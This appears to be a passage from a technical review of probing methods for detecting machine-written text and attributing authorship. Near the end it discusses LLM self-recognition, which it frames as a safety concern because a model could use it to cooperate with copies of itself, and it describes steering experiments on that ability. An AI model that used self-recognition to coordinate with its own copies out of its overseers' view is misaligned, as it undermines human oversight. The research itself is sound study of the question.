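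A single scale may not capture every kind of machine involvement. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (*SV-Detect*, 2026) first trained a related detector on polished texts only, and it did best on texts that a model had written outright. When they fitted separate directions for generated, polished and rewritten text, detection of the two edited kinds improved substantially. They used more training data in that version, too, so the extra directions may not account for all of the improvement. A correlation across hundreds of texts also doesn't show that one essay's score is a usable estimate of how much of it a machine wrote.

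### Does compression explain the separation?

Quaremba and colleagues offer a geometric account of why a linear probe works. They treat the activations of many texts at one layer as a cloud of points and measure the cloud's shape. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its singular values, which measure its spread along successive principal axes, then

anisotropy = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²,

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

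A cloud with equal spread along four axes and none along the rest has an anisotropy of 0.25 and an effective rank of 4. If the cloud collapses onto one axis, both measures become 1. The third measure, entropy, is closely related to effective rank. The fourth, intrinsic dimension, uses distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many dimensions the cloud fills locally.

On Wikipedia texts, the representations of machine text had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension than those of human text at most layers, and higher anisotropy at most middle and later layers. This means the representations of machine text were more alike and varied in fewer ways. The same broad pattern appeared in other domains and benchmarks. Quaremba and colleagues call it a plausible explanation of why a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of text.

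This is probably not the main explanation, because a linear probe depends on where the clouds are, and these measures mostly describe their shape. Adding the same vector to every machine activation could create or destroy the separation without changing the machine cloud's anisotropy, which they compute after subtracting the mean, or its intrinsic dimension, which depends only on distances. If this shift made the two means equal, and there were equal numbers of human and machine texts, the slope given earlier would be zero at w = 0, so logistic regression would learn nothing, however compressed the machine cloud was. Compression can help only when the means differ, by reducing the overlap between the clouds.

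Results across datasets support the same conclusion. Quaremba and colleagues note that the differences in shape were sometimes smaller in datasets with several generators or with attacks such as paraphrasing. DetectRL has both, yet the averaged probe separated its human and machine texts perfectly. One of the 16 other detectors uses only intrinsic dimension, which it measures within each text using a different model. Its AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.77.

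The compression may also come partly from how people build datasets. A few generators answering similar prompts will produce less varied texts than thousands of human writers. Comparing texts by many generators, under varied prompts, with texts by a single person could test this. If the probe still worked when the activations for human texts were less spread out than those for machine texts, compression would be a side effect of the data and not the reason the probe can separate the two.

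### Other ways to find and use a direction

RepreGuard, SV-Detect and *Steer-to-Detect* all score texts by projecting activations onto a direction, as a linear probe does, but they find the direction in different ways.

| Method | Tokens | How it finds the direction | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaremba and colleagues | Last | Logistic regression | All, averaged or joined |
| *RepreGuard* | All, averaged | First principal component of human–machine differences | All, averaged |
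| *SV-Detect* | All, averaged | Logistic regression | All, with learned weights |
| *Steer-to-Detect* | A final share of the text | Difference of means, after a learned change to the activations | Last few, averaged |

RepreGuard starts from pairs of human and machine texts. At each layer, it takes the difference between the two activations in every pair and uses PCA to find the main axis of these differences. It projects each token's activation onto that axis and averages the results over tokens and layers to score the text. It sets the score threshold to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on the training texts. With 512 training pairs, Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.963 on familiar data from DetectRL.

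The weak point is the PCA, which in its standard form first subtracts the average difference that a difference-of-means probe uses. Take the six texts above and pair them so that the differences are (0, −2), (4, 2) and (2, 0). After subtracting their average, (2, 0), what remains lies along the diagonal, so PCA returns the topic axis. Quaremba and colleagues remark that RepreGuard's direction is often the same as the difference of means, which can happen if one skips the subtraction and the average difference is large. When they ran RepreGuard on TSM-Bench, where the differences are subtle, its AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60.

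Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tried three kinds of direction for SV-Detect: logistic regression, difference of means and the first principal component of paired differences. Logistic regression held up best on unfamiliar domains, and they made it the default. They call the directions "steering vectors", a term for vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, but SV-Detect adds nothing. For each layer it computes the cosine between the text's average activation and the direction:

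sₗ = (aₗ · vₗ) / ‖aₗ‖.

Dividing by the activation's length keeps layers with large activations from dominating. A second logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each layer's score. It trains on the same texts used to fit the directions, so its training scores separate human from machine text better than scores on new texts will. Fitting the directions on one part of the training set and the layer weights on another avoids this problem.

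SV-Detect's AUCs on familiar DetectRL data were 0.998 or higher with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, as the reader. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also passed the directions through the output layers of four reader models to see which tokens the directions pointed towards. "Utilizing" and "endeavors" appeared on the machine side for all four models, while casual words such as "anyway" and "basically" were common on the human side. They warn that such readings are noisy at any single layer.

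In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li do add a vector. They insert it at a middle layer for every token, and the remaining layers of the frozen model process the changed activations. The method then averages activations over the last few layers and the final part of the text, scales the result f to length 1 and computes (μ₁ − μ₀) · f, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average directions of machine and human texts. During training, the probability that a text is machine-written is

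q = σ(β(μ₁ − μ₀) · f),

where β is a fixed constant. This is logistic regression with the weights tied to the two means. Training mainly adjusts the added vector, so that the model's own later layers push the two groups apart.

A high score from this method is therefore evidence about the altered model, and doesn't show that the groups were linearly separable when the model processed the texts normally. Without the added vector, the two groups' scores overlapped much more. But that comparison still used the means to score texts, so it doesn't show how well logistic regression would have separated the groups using the unaltered activations.

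Results also depended heavily on the reader model. The average AUC was above 0.99 with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B, but 0.82 with GPT-Neo-2.7B and 0.69 with Mistral-7B. Liang and Li suggest that human and machine activations are too entangled in the weaker cases. That can't fully explain the GPT-Neo result, because SV-Detect, a different linear method, did very well with the same model's activations on texts from the same benchmark, although the tests were not identical.

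Liang and Li set their threshold on separate human texts, so that a chosen share α of them scores above it. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true false positive rate then differs from α by at most

√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + 1/n,

where n is the number of human texts used. The guarantee holds for new texts of the same kind, and it is loose for small n. With 1,000 human texts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, so a threshold set for 1% guarantees only that the true rate is below about 5.4%. With 10,000 texts the margin falls to 1.4 points. The method doesn't depend on how the scores arise, so a builder can set the threshold of an ordinary linear probe in the same way.

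## Training a sparse probe on a few features

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, and the builder can learn almost nothing from reading them about why an essay scored as machine-written. A sparse probe uses only a few inputs, so the builder can find the words that activate each one and decide whether it is related to authorship. If the input with the largest weight responds to full stops, the builder knows to check the dataset's punctuation before trusting the probe.

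This works only if each input has a recognisable meaning. Most single entries of an activation don't have one, because an entry can respond to several unrelated things. Recent sparse probes for detecting machine-written text therefore use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of features f:

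f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, h has 2,304 entries and a commonly used SAE has 16,384 features. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training looks for the matrices and constants that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The first part is large when the rebuilt activation is far from the original, and the second part penalises active features. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the SAE describes h as a sum of a few directions. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it exactly from the first two directions, with feature values of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a value of 5. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature.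 The columns need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature value and lengthening every column.

SAE training uses no source labels, so researchers can take an existing SAE and train only the probe. The main sparse-probe studies of machine text use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text for Gemma models. Its SAEs replace ReLU with a variant that also sets small positive values to zero.

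An SAE never rebuilds the activation exactly. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope SAEs further on texts from the COLING contest. The SAEs still left 11% to 15% of the variance in the unmodified model's activations unexplained, with about 50 to 75 features active at a time. By the data processing inequality, the features can't reveal more about the source than the activation does, and they may reveal less.

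### From token features to a text's features

An SAE produces a list of feature values for each token, but the probe needs one list for the whole text. Kuznetsov and colleagues add up each feature's values over all tokens. Dugan and colleagues keep each feature's largest value. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly use the last token's features, as many studies of ordinary probes do.

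The sum of a feature's activations grows with the length of the text, so a classifier can use it to tell long texts from short ones. The maximum depends less on length but ignores repetition, so a text that uses a stock phrase ten times may look the same as one that uses it once. The last token's features may miss a revealing phrase in the middle of the text, because a feature that responds to that phrase is often inactive by the last token.

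### Selecting the features

One simple way to select features is to compare their averages. For each feature, compute

dᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over machine texts − mean of fᵢ over human texts|,

keep the k features with the largest values and train a logistic regression on them. The alternative is to start from all the features and let training remove most of them. L1 regularisation does this by replacing the squared penalty on the weights, λ‖w‖², with

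λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The pull of the squared penalty weakens as a weight shrinks, so weights rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard on small and large weights, and a weight stays at zero unless its feature lowers the loss by enough to pay for it. Dugan and colleagues apply the penalty after every training step:

w ← sign(w) · max(|w| − ηλ, 0),

where η is the learning rate. With their settings (η = 0.03 and λ = 0.1), each step moves every weight 0.003 closer to zero and stops it there.

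The two methods can disagree. Suppose, for example, that feature A responds to "it is important to note", feature B to formal connecting words, and feature C to sentences that start with "I".

| Text | A | B | C | A − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Human 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Machine 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Machine 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Machine 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

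The averages differ by 2 for A, 1.33 for B and 1 for C, so for k = 2 the first method selects A and B. But B is always two-thirds of A, so it adds no information, and the formal human text, Human 3, has the same values as the machine texts on both features. A and C together separate the groups, as the last column shows. Training with a weak L1 penalty selects this pair. Moving any weight on B to A, at two-thirds of the size, gives the same scores with a smaller penalty, while C is needed to distinguish Human 3 from the machine texts.

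Kantamneni and colleagues combine the methods. They select the k features with the largest mean difference, then fit an L1-regularised probe to them. Redundant features do less harm when k is large. The mean difference also depends on scale, so a feature with strong but erratic activations can displace a weaker, more reliable one. Dugan and colleagues found that their features' raw values spanned several orders of magnitude. They divide each feature by its root mean square over the training texts, so the penalty applies more equally across features and inactive features stay at zero.

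Neither method determines how many features are enough. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 for probes that are easy to read and 128 for accuracy, and on almost all their datasets AUC kept rising as they added features. Dugan and colleagues tuned the penalty so that a typical text would activate 30 to 100 of the features with nonzero weight, then chose the setting in that range with the best F1 score. A list of 100 features is still long for a student who wants to contest a decision. A builder could plot AUC against the number of features and stop where adding more no longer raises AUC much.

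### General and specific features

Kuznetsov and colleagues applied SAEs to every second layer of Gemma-2-2B and trained boosted trees, a classifier built from many small decision trees, on the summed features. Layer 16 gave the most useful features. They also tested each feature alone, with a simple threshold, on subsets of the COLING data that each came from one domain or one generator. Some features worked across many subsets and others on only a few.

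| Feature at layer 16 | Where it works | What the researchers associate it with |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Many domains and generators | Excessive complexity |
| 4645 | Many domains and generators | Assertive claims |
| 12390 | arXiv papers | Overcomplicated syntax |
| 6513 | Finance answers | Excessive detail |
| 4560 | Reddit | Speculative links |
| 4773 | Wikipedia | Invented facts |
| 8689 | GPT-3.5 and later GPT models | Very sensitive to sentence length |
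| 14919 | BLOOM, an open model from 2022 | Very sensitive to sentence length |

The general features worked well on text from GPT-3.5 and later models, Llama and Gemma, especially in finance, medicine and Wikipedia-style text. Student essays and Yelp reviews were the hardest domains. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the models imitated people more closely in these two domains, so features linked to overcomplicated writing had less to detect.

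Features 3608 and 4645 scored below chance on texts from the older Flan and T0 models. These models may have written more plainly than people, reversing the relationship between the features and machine authorship. But the score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for human texts and the F1 for machine texts, and it can also fall below chance when a feature is uninformative. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, random guessing gives about 0.5, while calling every text human gives 0.33. Summing over tokens could also have contributed if the older models' texts were short and so had low totals. In each case, a sparse probe built mainly on these two features would miss many texts from Flan and T0.

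The meanings in the table are the researchers' interpretations of highly activating texts and of text the model generated while they strengthened a feature. Neuronpedia, a public site with automatic descriptions of SAE features, links feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and 4645 to keywords on diabetes. Both kinds of description could be partly right. A feature may activate most strongly on mathematics and moderately on convoluted prose, and the moderate activations may be what separates human from machine text. Someone building a probe who relied on Neuronpedia's description could easily discard 3608 as irrelevant.

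### Writing and scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can read examples for tens of thousands of features, so Dugan and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describe them. For each feature, they sorted the training texts by the feature's highest activation in each, divided them into bins from weak to strong, and added a bin of texts in which the feature was inactive. They drew ten texts from across the bins and cut each to a short passage around the most active token. They gave the model the passages with the active words marked, and it wrote a description of at most 20 words. Including weak and moderate activations should help with cases like 3608.

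The same model then received the description and 50 marked passages and guessed which bin each came from. The feature's score is the rank correlation between these guesses and the true bins. A score of 1 means the description predicts the order perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help. Dugan and colleagues kept only features that scored above 0.7 and trained the probe on those, so that every feature in an explanation has a tested description. Roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the features passed the cut-off, depending on the model and SAE.

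A score near 0.7 from 50 passages has a standard error of about 0.07, so some descriptions of features just above the cut-off would fail on a second set of passages. The test is also easier than an auditor's task, because the passages already have the relevant words marked.

Even a description with a perfect score can be wrong. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello". The description "the word Tom" would score perfectly although it is too broad. Dugan and colleagues checked some features informally by turning the descriptions into search patterns and comparing the matches with the features' real activations. About half the descriptions were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

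Descriptions can also be too narrow. In one of their worked examples, the classifier gives a Llama 3 answer about a newborn's blood test an 89% probability of being machine-written. One feature supplies 2.10 of the 3.10 points that push the score towards "machine". Its description refers to phrases AI models use when declining personal questions, but in this text the feature is active on the words "Please note that". An auditor who read only the description would think the answer contained a refusal.

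Some feature descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. Its description mentioned numerical data, but the feature mostly responded to punctuation, which led the researchers to discover that the human and ChatGPT texts in the dataset ended differently. If a description doesn't fit what its feature can predict, it may be wrong. Not every error can be caught this way, so anyone building a probe should read the passages that activate at least the most heavily weighted features.

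### Results on familiar data

Dugan and colleagues built three versions of their classifier for the COLING data, each using features from layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 of Gemma-2-2B. The first uses the Gemma Scope SAEs as published. For the second, they trained those SAEs further on the contest texts. For the third, they fine-tuned the whole language model to detect machine text, then trained SAEs on its activations. The results below are for development texts from the same sources as the training texts, with the true positive rate measured at a 5% false positive rate.

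| Classifier | AUC, all features | AUC, described features | True positive rate, all features | True positive rate, described features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAEs | 0.971 | 0.952 | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| SAEs trained further | 0.978 | 0.969 | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Fine-tuned model and SAEs | 0.995 | 0.992 | 98.1% | 96.7% |

For comparison, the fine-tuned model reached an AUC of 0.998 without an SAE. A probe on a standard set of more than 930 hand-designed features, such as counts of punctuation marks and function words, reached 0.819. The SAE features therefore separate these texts much better than the hand-designed ones.

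Using only described features lowers the true positive rate more noticeably than the AUC. With the published SAEs, the AUC falls by 0.019, but the share of machine texts that the classifier misses rises from 16% to 24.5%. Further training on contest texts roughly halves the loss in AUC. Dugan and colleagues used the same development texts to choose the penalty and a version of the fine-tuned model, but with more than 260,000 texts, this probably raised the scores very little.

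The third version is the most accurate, but it isn't a probe of an ordinary reader model, because fine-tuning has already reorganised the activations around the labels. At layer 22, its SAE has only about 7 features active at a time, compared with 74 for the unmodified model. This makes the third version useful for explaining a detector's decisions, while the first two are better for showing what a language model represents without training on source labels.

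Boosted trees, which can use combinations of features, raised the AUC for the published SAEs from 0.971 to 0.989. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the features mostly act independently. This simplifies the explanations, since each feature's contribution to a logistic regression is its value times its weight.

These results can't tell us how much performance is lost by restricting the probe to a few features, because Dugan and colleagues did not train an ordinary linear probe on the same activations. The fine-tuned model is a poor substitute for that probe because fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights. The SAE features would lose nothing if an ordinary linear probe scored 0.97 on these texts, but a good deal if it scored 0.99.

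### Do sparse probes beat dense ones?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with dense probes, which use the whole activation, on 113 datasets with two labels each. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence follows from another and telling human from ChatGPT text. The dense methods included logistic regression, boosted trees, small neural networks and two others, and the researchers tried ten settings for each. Most tests used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and at most 1,024 training examples.

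The researchers imagined a builder who trains several probes and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the choices slightly lowered the average test AUC, and the builder would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The researchers had expected SAE probes to help when examples were few, labels were unbalanced or some labels were wrong, but they found no average gain in those settings either. Dense probes also did better in a direct comparison without the selection step.

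One case suggests that a very sparse probe can sometimes resist bad labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences. But when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random across all their datasets, SAE probes had no general advantage. Source probes may also face bad labels, because people may have used a chatbot to write some of the texts labeled "human".

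Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues also varied how the probes combined tokens. A win means the SAE probe outperformed the dense probe it was compared with on a dataset.

| SAE probe | Dense competitor | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Largest value over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or learned token weights, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

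The learned token weights follow the formula in the previous section. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets for these tests but list results for 46. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% comes from five datasets. The drop is in the direction they claim, but the exact rates would probably change with another sample.

### Baselines, pooling or the task?

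Pooling explains part of the disagreement, since it raised the number of SAE wins from one to nine against the same dense probe. But dense probes can benefit from pooling too. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a post about probes with learned token weights, cites a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues in which last-token probes did worse than every method that combined tokens. So beating a last-token probe is weak evidence for SAE features. The best choice still depends on the data, since Quaremba and colleagues found that the last token did better than the mean on Wikipedia editing tasks.

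The dense probe also needs a pooling method that suits dense activations. Kantamneni and colleagues make this point about Bricken and colleagues' earlier positive result (2024), which compared the largest SAE feature values over a text with the largest values of each raw activation entry. A large SAE feature value means that some pattern is present, but a large value in a single raw entry usually has no such meaning, and taking each entry's maximum mixes values from unrelated tokens. Pooling raw activations this way worked poorly in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests.

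The comparison by Kuznetsov and colleagues has a related weakness, because it used boosted trees for both SAE features and averaged activations. The SAE features did better on the COLING texts, but a tree splits on one input at a time, which suits them. A useful direction in a dense activation is usually spread over hundreds of entries, and a tree needs many splits to approximate what logistic regression can do with one weighted sum. Logistic regression was the dense method that most often came first in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. The reported advantage of SAE features may therefore disappear against a tuned linear probe.

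The type of task could still matter, because many of the 113 tasks concern a fact about a short text, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, while signs of machine writing can be scattered through a long one. Two of the pooled datasets contain both human and machine text. On one, the best dense probe had an AUC of 0.998 and the best SAE probe 0.997. On the other, which has the difference in text endings, the figures were 0.979 and 0.970. SAE features showed no advantage for source detection on either dataset, but this is limited evidence, since there are only two datasets and the first leaves almost no room for improvement.

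The apparent advantage in accuracy thus most likely comes from weak dense baselines, including ones that pooled badly or not at all. Dugan and colleagues themselves cite earlier findings that SAE probes do about as well as dense linear probes but no better, and they argue for SAE features because people can inspect them. A direct test would train both kinds of probe on the COLING texts, using the same layers and splits and tuning the pooling for each. Because the COLING training set is much larger, this test would also show whether the results from 1,024 examples hold with more data.

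Builders can inspect dense probes too, so inspection is a weaker argument for SAEs than it may seem. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense human-versus-ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest scores. Most were punctuation, so the dense probe would have exposed the same flaw in the dataset. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the researchers had thought only SAE probes could do this and were surprised when the simpler check worked. But a dense probe gives a single ranking of tokens, in which a strong cue can hide weaker ones. With an SAE probe, the builder can see the cues separately, remove one and retrain.

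A builder who needs both accuracy and explanations can train a dense probe and a sparse one on the same texts. The sparse probe's features explain only its own decisions, because two probes can reach similar AUCs using different cues. The builder can check for this by comparing the two probes' scores on each text. If the probes wrongly flag different human texts, the builder shouldn't use the sparse probe's explanations to justify the dense probe's decisions.

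## Probing for the author, the generating model and the speaker

A probe can also predict which model wrote a text, which person wrote it, whether the reader model itself wrote it, or who is speaking in a conversation. With K possible sources, the probe learns a weight vector and a constant for each one and turns the K scores into probabilities:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

With K equally common sources, guessing is right 1/K of the time. Researchers have published far fewer probing experiments on author, generating model and speaker than on whether a human or a machine wrote the text, and each of these three labels has its own confound.

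### Which model wrote the text

Quaremba and colleagues found that each generator and each domain occupies its own region of Llama-3-8B's activation space, which suggests that a linear probe could learn to identify the generator. There appears to be no published test of such a probe on several ordinary models. The nearest experiment is in *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which makes variants of a single model by adding a different fixed vector to its activations while it writes. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units predicts the variant from the activation at each token, and a majority vote over tokens gives the prediction for the whole text. No prompt appears in both the training and test sets. Because the experimenters create the differences between the variants and can make them large, success would be weak evidence that a probe can distinguish models that differ only because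 of their training.

Models from one family can be very hard to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests text classifiers on such pairs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best accuracy was 92.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet 4, but only 65.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 against the 70-billion one. These classifiers aren't probes, and a probe might do better or worse, but the results suggest that a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between pairs. Suppose a probe chooses among ten models, two from each of five families. If it always gets the family right but guesses between the two models, its accuracy is 50%, five times the rate for guessing among all ten, even though it can't distinguish models within a family. A table of how often the probe confuses each pair would show this.

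Unseen models cause a different problem, because the K probabilities always add up to 1. If a text gets scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three known generators, the probe gives the first a probability of 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, because only the differences between scores matter. The probe can therefore give a known generator a high probability even when the text is unlike anything in the training data. To measure this, a builder can leave one generator out of training and count how often the probe gives another one a high probability for its texts. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) hold out whole model families, but their detector only classifies whether a machine wrote the text, and it is a fine-tuned BERT rather than a probe on a frozen model.

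The confound specific to generator labels is how the dataset's builder ran each model. If one generator always wrote at a low temperature and another at a high one, the probe could learn to recognise the temperature. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that attribution is sensitive to the prompt and the decoding settings.

It is harder to say whether formatting is a confound, because it partly reflects how the model tends to write. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a study in which markdown elements alone, such as headings and bullet points, were enough to identify which of five chat systems wrote a text 73.1% of the time. But an instruction to answer in plain prose could remove most of these clues. A fair test would run every generator with the same prompts and settings, and keep at least one prompt style out of training.

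### Which person wrote the text

Suppose Ana writes only about football and Ben only about tax. Treat a text's activation as the sum of a topic part t and a style part s. The difference between the two authors' average activations is then

(t_football − t_tax) + (s_Ana − s_Ben).

The data contain only this sum, so no analysis of them can separate the two parts. A probe that uses only topic and a probe that uses only style could both classify every text correctly. More texts by Ana about football wouldn't help, and neither would a grouped split, because the held-out texts would still have the same link between author and topic.

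If Ben also writes about football, the topic part cancels when the builder compares his football texts with Ana's, leaving s_Ana − s_Ben. A text by Ana about tax makes the test stricter still. Let the first entry of an activation represent topic and the second style:

| Text | Activation | Similarity to Ana on football | Similarity using style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on football | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
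| Ana on tax | (−2, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| Ben on football | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 |

Similarity here is the dot product. When whole activations are compared, Ana's football text is more similar to Ben's football text than to her own tax text. Only a comparison based on style identifies the right author.

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, used comparisons of this kind on research papers. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-base, a model with 149 million parameters, to give passages by the same team of authors a higher similarity than passages by different teams. One version averages the activations of each passage before comparing them. Another compares tokens directly:

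similarity = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ),

so every token in one passage is matched with the most similar token in the other. The researchers tested both on 148 triplets of passages of about 130 tokens, in which the model had to prefer a second passage by the same team to one by other authors.

| What the model had to distinguish | Errors, averaged | Errors, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Same team from unrelated authors in the same field | 10% | 2% |
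| Same team from a team with some of the same members | 44% | 36% |
| Same team writing in another field from unrelated authors in the original field | 12.5% | 4.2% |

The last row is the best evidence that the model uses something other than topic, because matching by field would give the wrong answer, yet the token-by-token version made only two errors in 48. The first row is weaker evidence because two papers by one team often share a narrow subject, while two papers from the same field may not. Even in the last row, a team's favourite methods or references could carry over between fields. The triplets also come from only ten teams. In a harder test that required searching a large collection, the token-by-token version found 49% of same-team passages in its top 20 results, and the averaging version found 12%.

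These models are fine-tuned for authorship, so their scores don't show what a frozen reader model represents. Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, but to predict nine measures of style, including word length, punctuation density and the frequency of function words. The probes predicted these about equally well at every layer of every model, including E5, an encoder trained to match texts by meaning, which found only 17% of same-team passages in the search test. Style can therefore be easy to measure in a reader model that isn't good at telling authors apart.

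Kulumba and colleagues also argue that the authorship signal forms at an earlier layer in the averaging version. They replaced the wrong passage's activations at one layer with the right passage's, let the later layers run, and checked whether the ranking recovered. The result is hard to interpret as they describe the test. If a model scores only its final activations, replacing all of a passage's activations at any layer should produce almost the same final activations as the right passage.

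Texts need to be chosen carefully even when the features seem unrelated to topic. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites Mikros and Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-neutral features correlated with topic. It also describes a method by Wegmann and colleagues that takes the different-author example from the same online conversation, which probably matches topic more closely than taking it from the same academic field.

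Topic can be a strong clue even without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher working on the problem. For 53% of the papers, at least one of the two was a co-author, compared with 12% when the model was given five topic keywords instead. The full text gave better results than either, so the model's success wasn't due to topic alone. Still, any claim to identify authors by style needs a topic-only baseline like this one.

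No published linear probe appears to identify individual authors from a frozen language model's activations. Andreas's probe recovered types of author in an artificial encyclopedia. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, remarks that Llama-3.1-70B is good at recognising famous human authors from a few snippets, but gives no figures, and the model may have memorised some of their writing. A better experiment would use, say, 20 little-known authors who have all written about the same four subjects. The experimenter would train the probe on three subjects and test it on the fourth. If every author contributed equally to each subject, a probe that relied only on topic would score 5%.

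### Whether the reader model wrote the text

The reader model and the generator can be the same model. A probe that distinguishes the model's own text from other text then tests self-recognition, which matters to safety researchers because a model could use it to cooperate with copies of itself. Here too, the model has only the words of the text as evidence.

Most experiments ask the model directly, and early results conflicted. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models have some ability to distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models did not consistently recognize their own outputs, because they chose the answer they considered best, whoever wrote it.

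Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied what cues the model uses to recognise its own writing. They showed it pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. It did well whether the other text came from a person or another model, partly because its own texts were usually longer. When all texts were cut to the same length, it could still tell its own from human ones, but mostly could not tell them from those of other chat models. Much of what it recognised was therefore probably a style that chat models share.

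They then showed one text at a time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model was more likely to claim its own text than the human one. The last column shows how often the model's own text had the lower perplexity, meaning that it was more predictable to the model.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model | Own text more predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
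| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations of legal, Reddit and other texts | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The base model, which lacks the chat model's further training, did no better than guessing. The chat model did only modestly better, and its result on the Wikipedia tasks could be due to chance. On three of the four datasets, it would have done better by picking the more predictable text as its own. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, correlated only weakly with the model's judgements (0.16 at most), so the model wasn't just claiming fluent text.

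To find a direction for self-recognition, Ackerman and Panickssery took the average difference between the model's activations on its own texts and on human texts, just before it answered. They balanced the answer letters and removed directions associated with words such as "yes" and "me". Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim or deny having written nearly any text. But they had built the vector from 290 pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly, so the true author and the model's verdict always agreed, and the vector could represent either. Removing it at layer 16 lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written them, which is consistent with the vector representing the verdict. The vector was also weakly related to the texts themselves, since activations on the model's own texts pointed slightly more along it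 than those on human texts, but this was also true of the base model.

A builder can separate a text's actual author from the model's verdict about who wrote it by including texts that the model mislabels. If the probe scores high on human texts that the model labels as its own, and low on texts that the model wrote but labels as someone else's, the probe has learned the verdict.

Familiarity is another possible explanation, because memorised text is also predictable to a model. G. tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model gave its own one-sentence summaries a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 of being its own, and gave well-known texts, such as passages from Shakespeare, a probability near zero. But it gave summaries by its base model just as high a probability as its own. When the model wrote as a librarian, it later claimed the text with a probability of 0.89, but when it wrote as a pirate,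 the probability was only 0.05. Across 22 such personas, this probability fell as the persona's activations moved further from those of the default assistant (a correlation of −0.88). The model therefore seems to recognise the assistant's usual voice as its own, rather than everything its weights produced. A definition of the label "own" needs to specify whether it includes text the model wrote as another persona.

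G. also looked for a direction that tracked the model's claims. None of the directions G. tested had a correlation above about 0.6, and G. suggests that the signal is spread over several features. A single linear probe might combine those features if it were trained directly on the authorship label, but G. didn't test this because the directions represented surprise and entropy.

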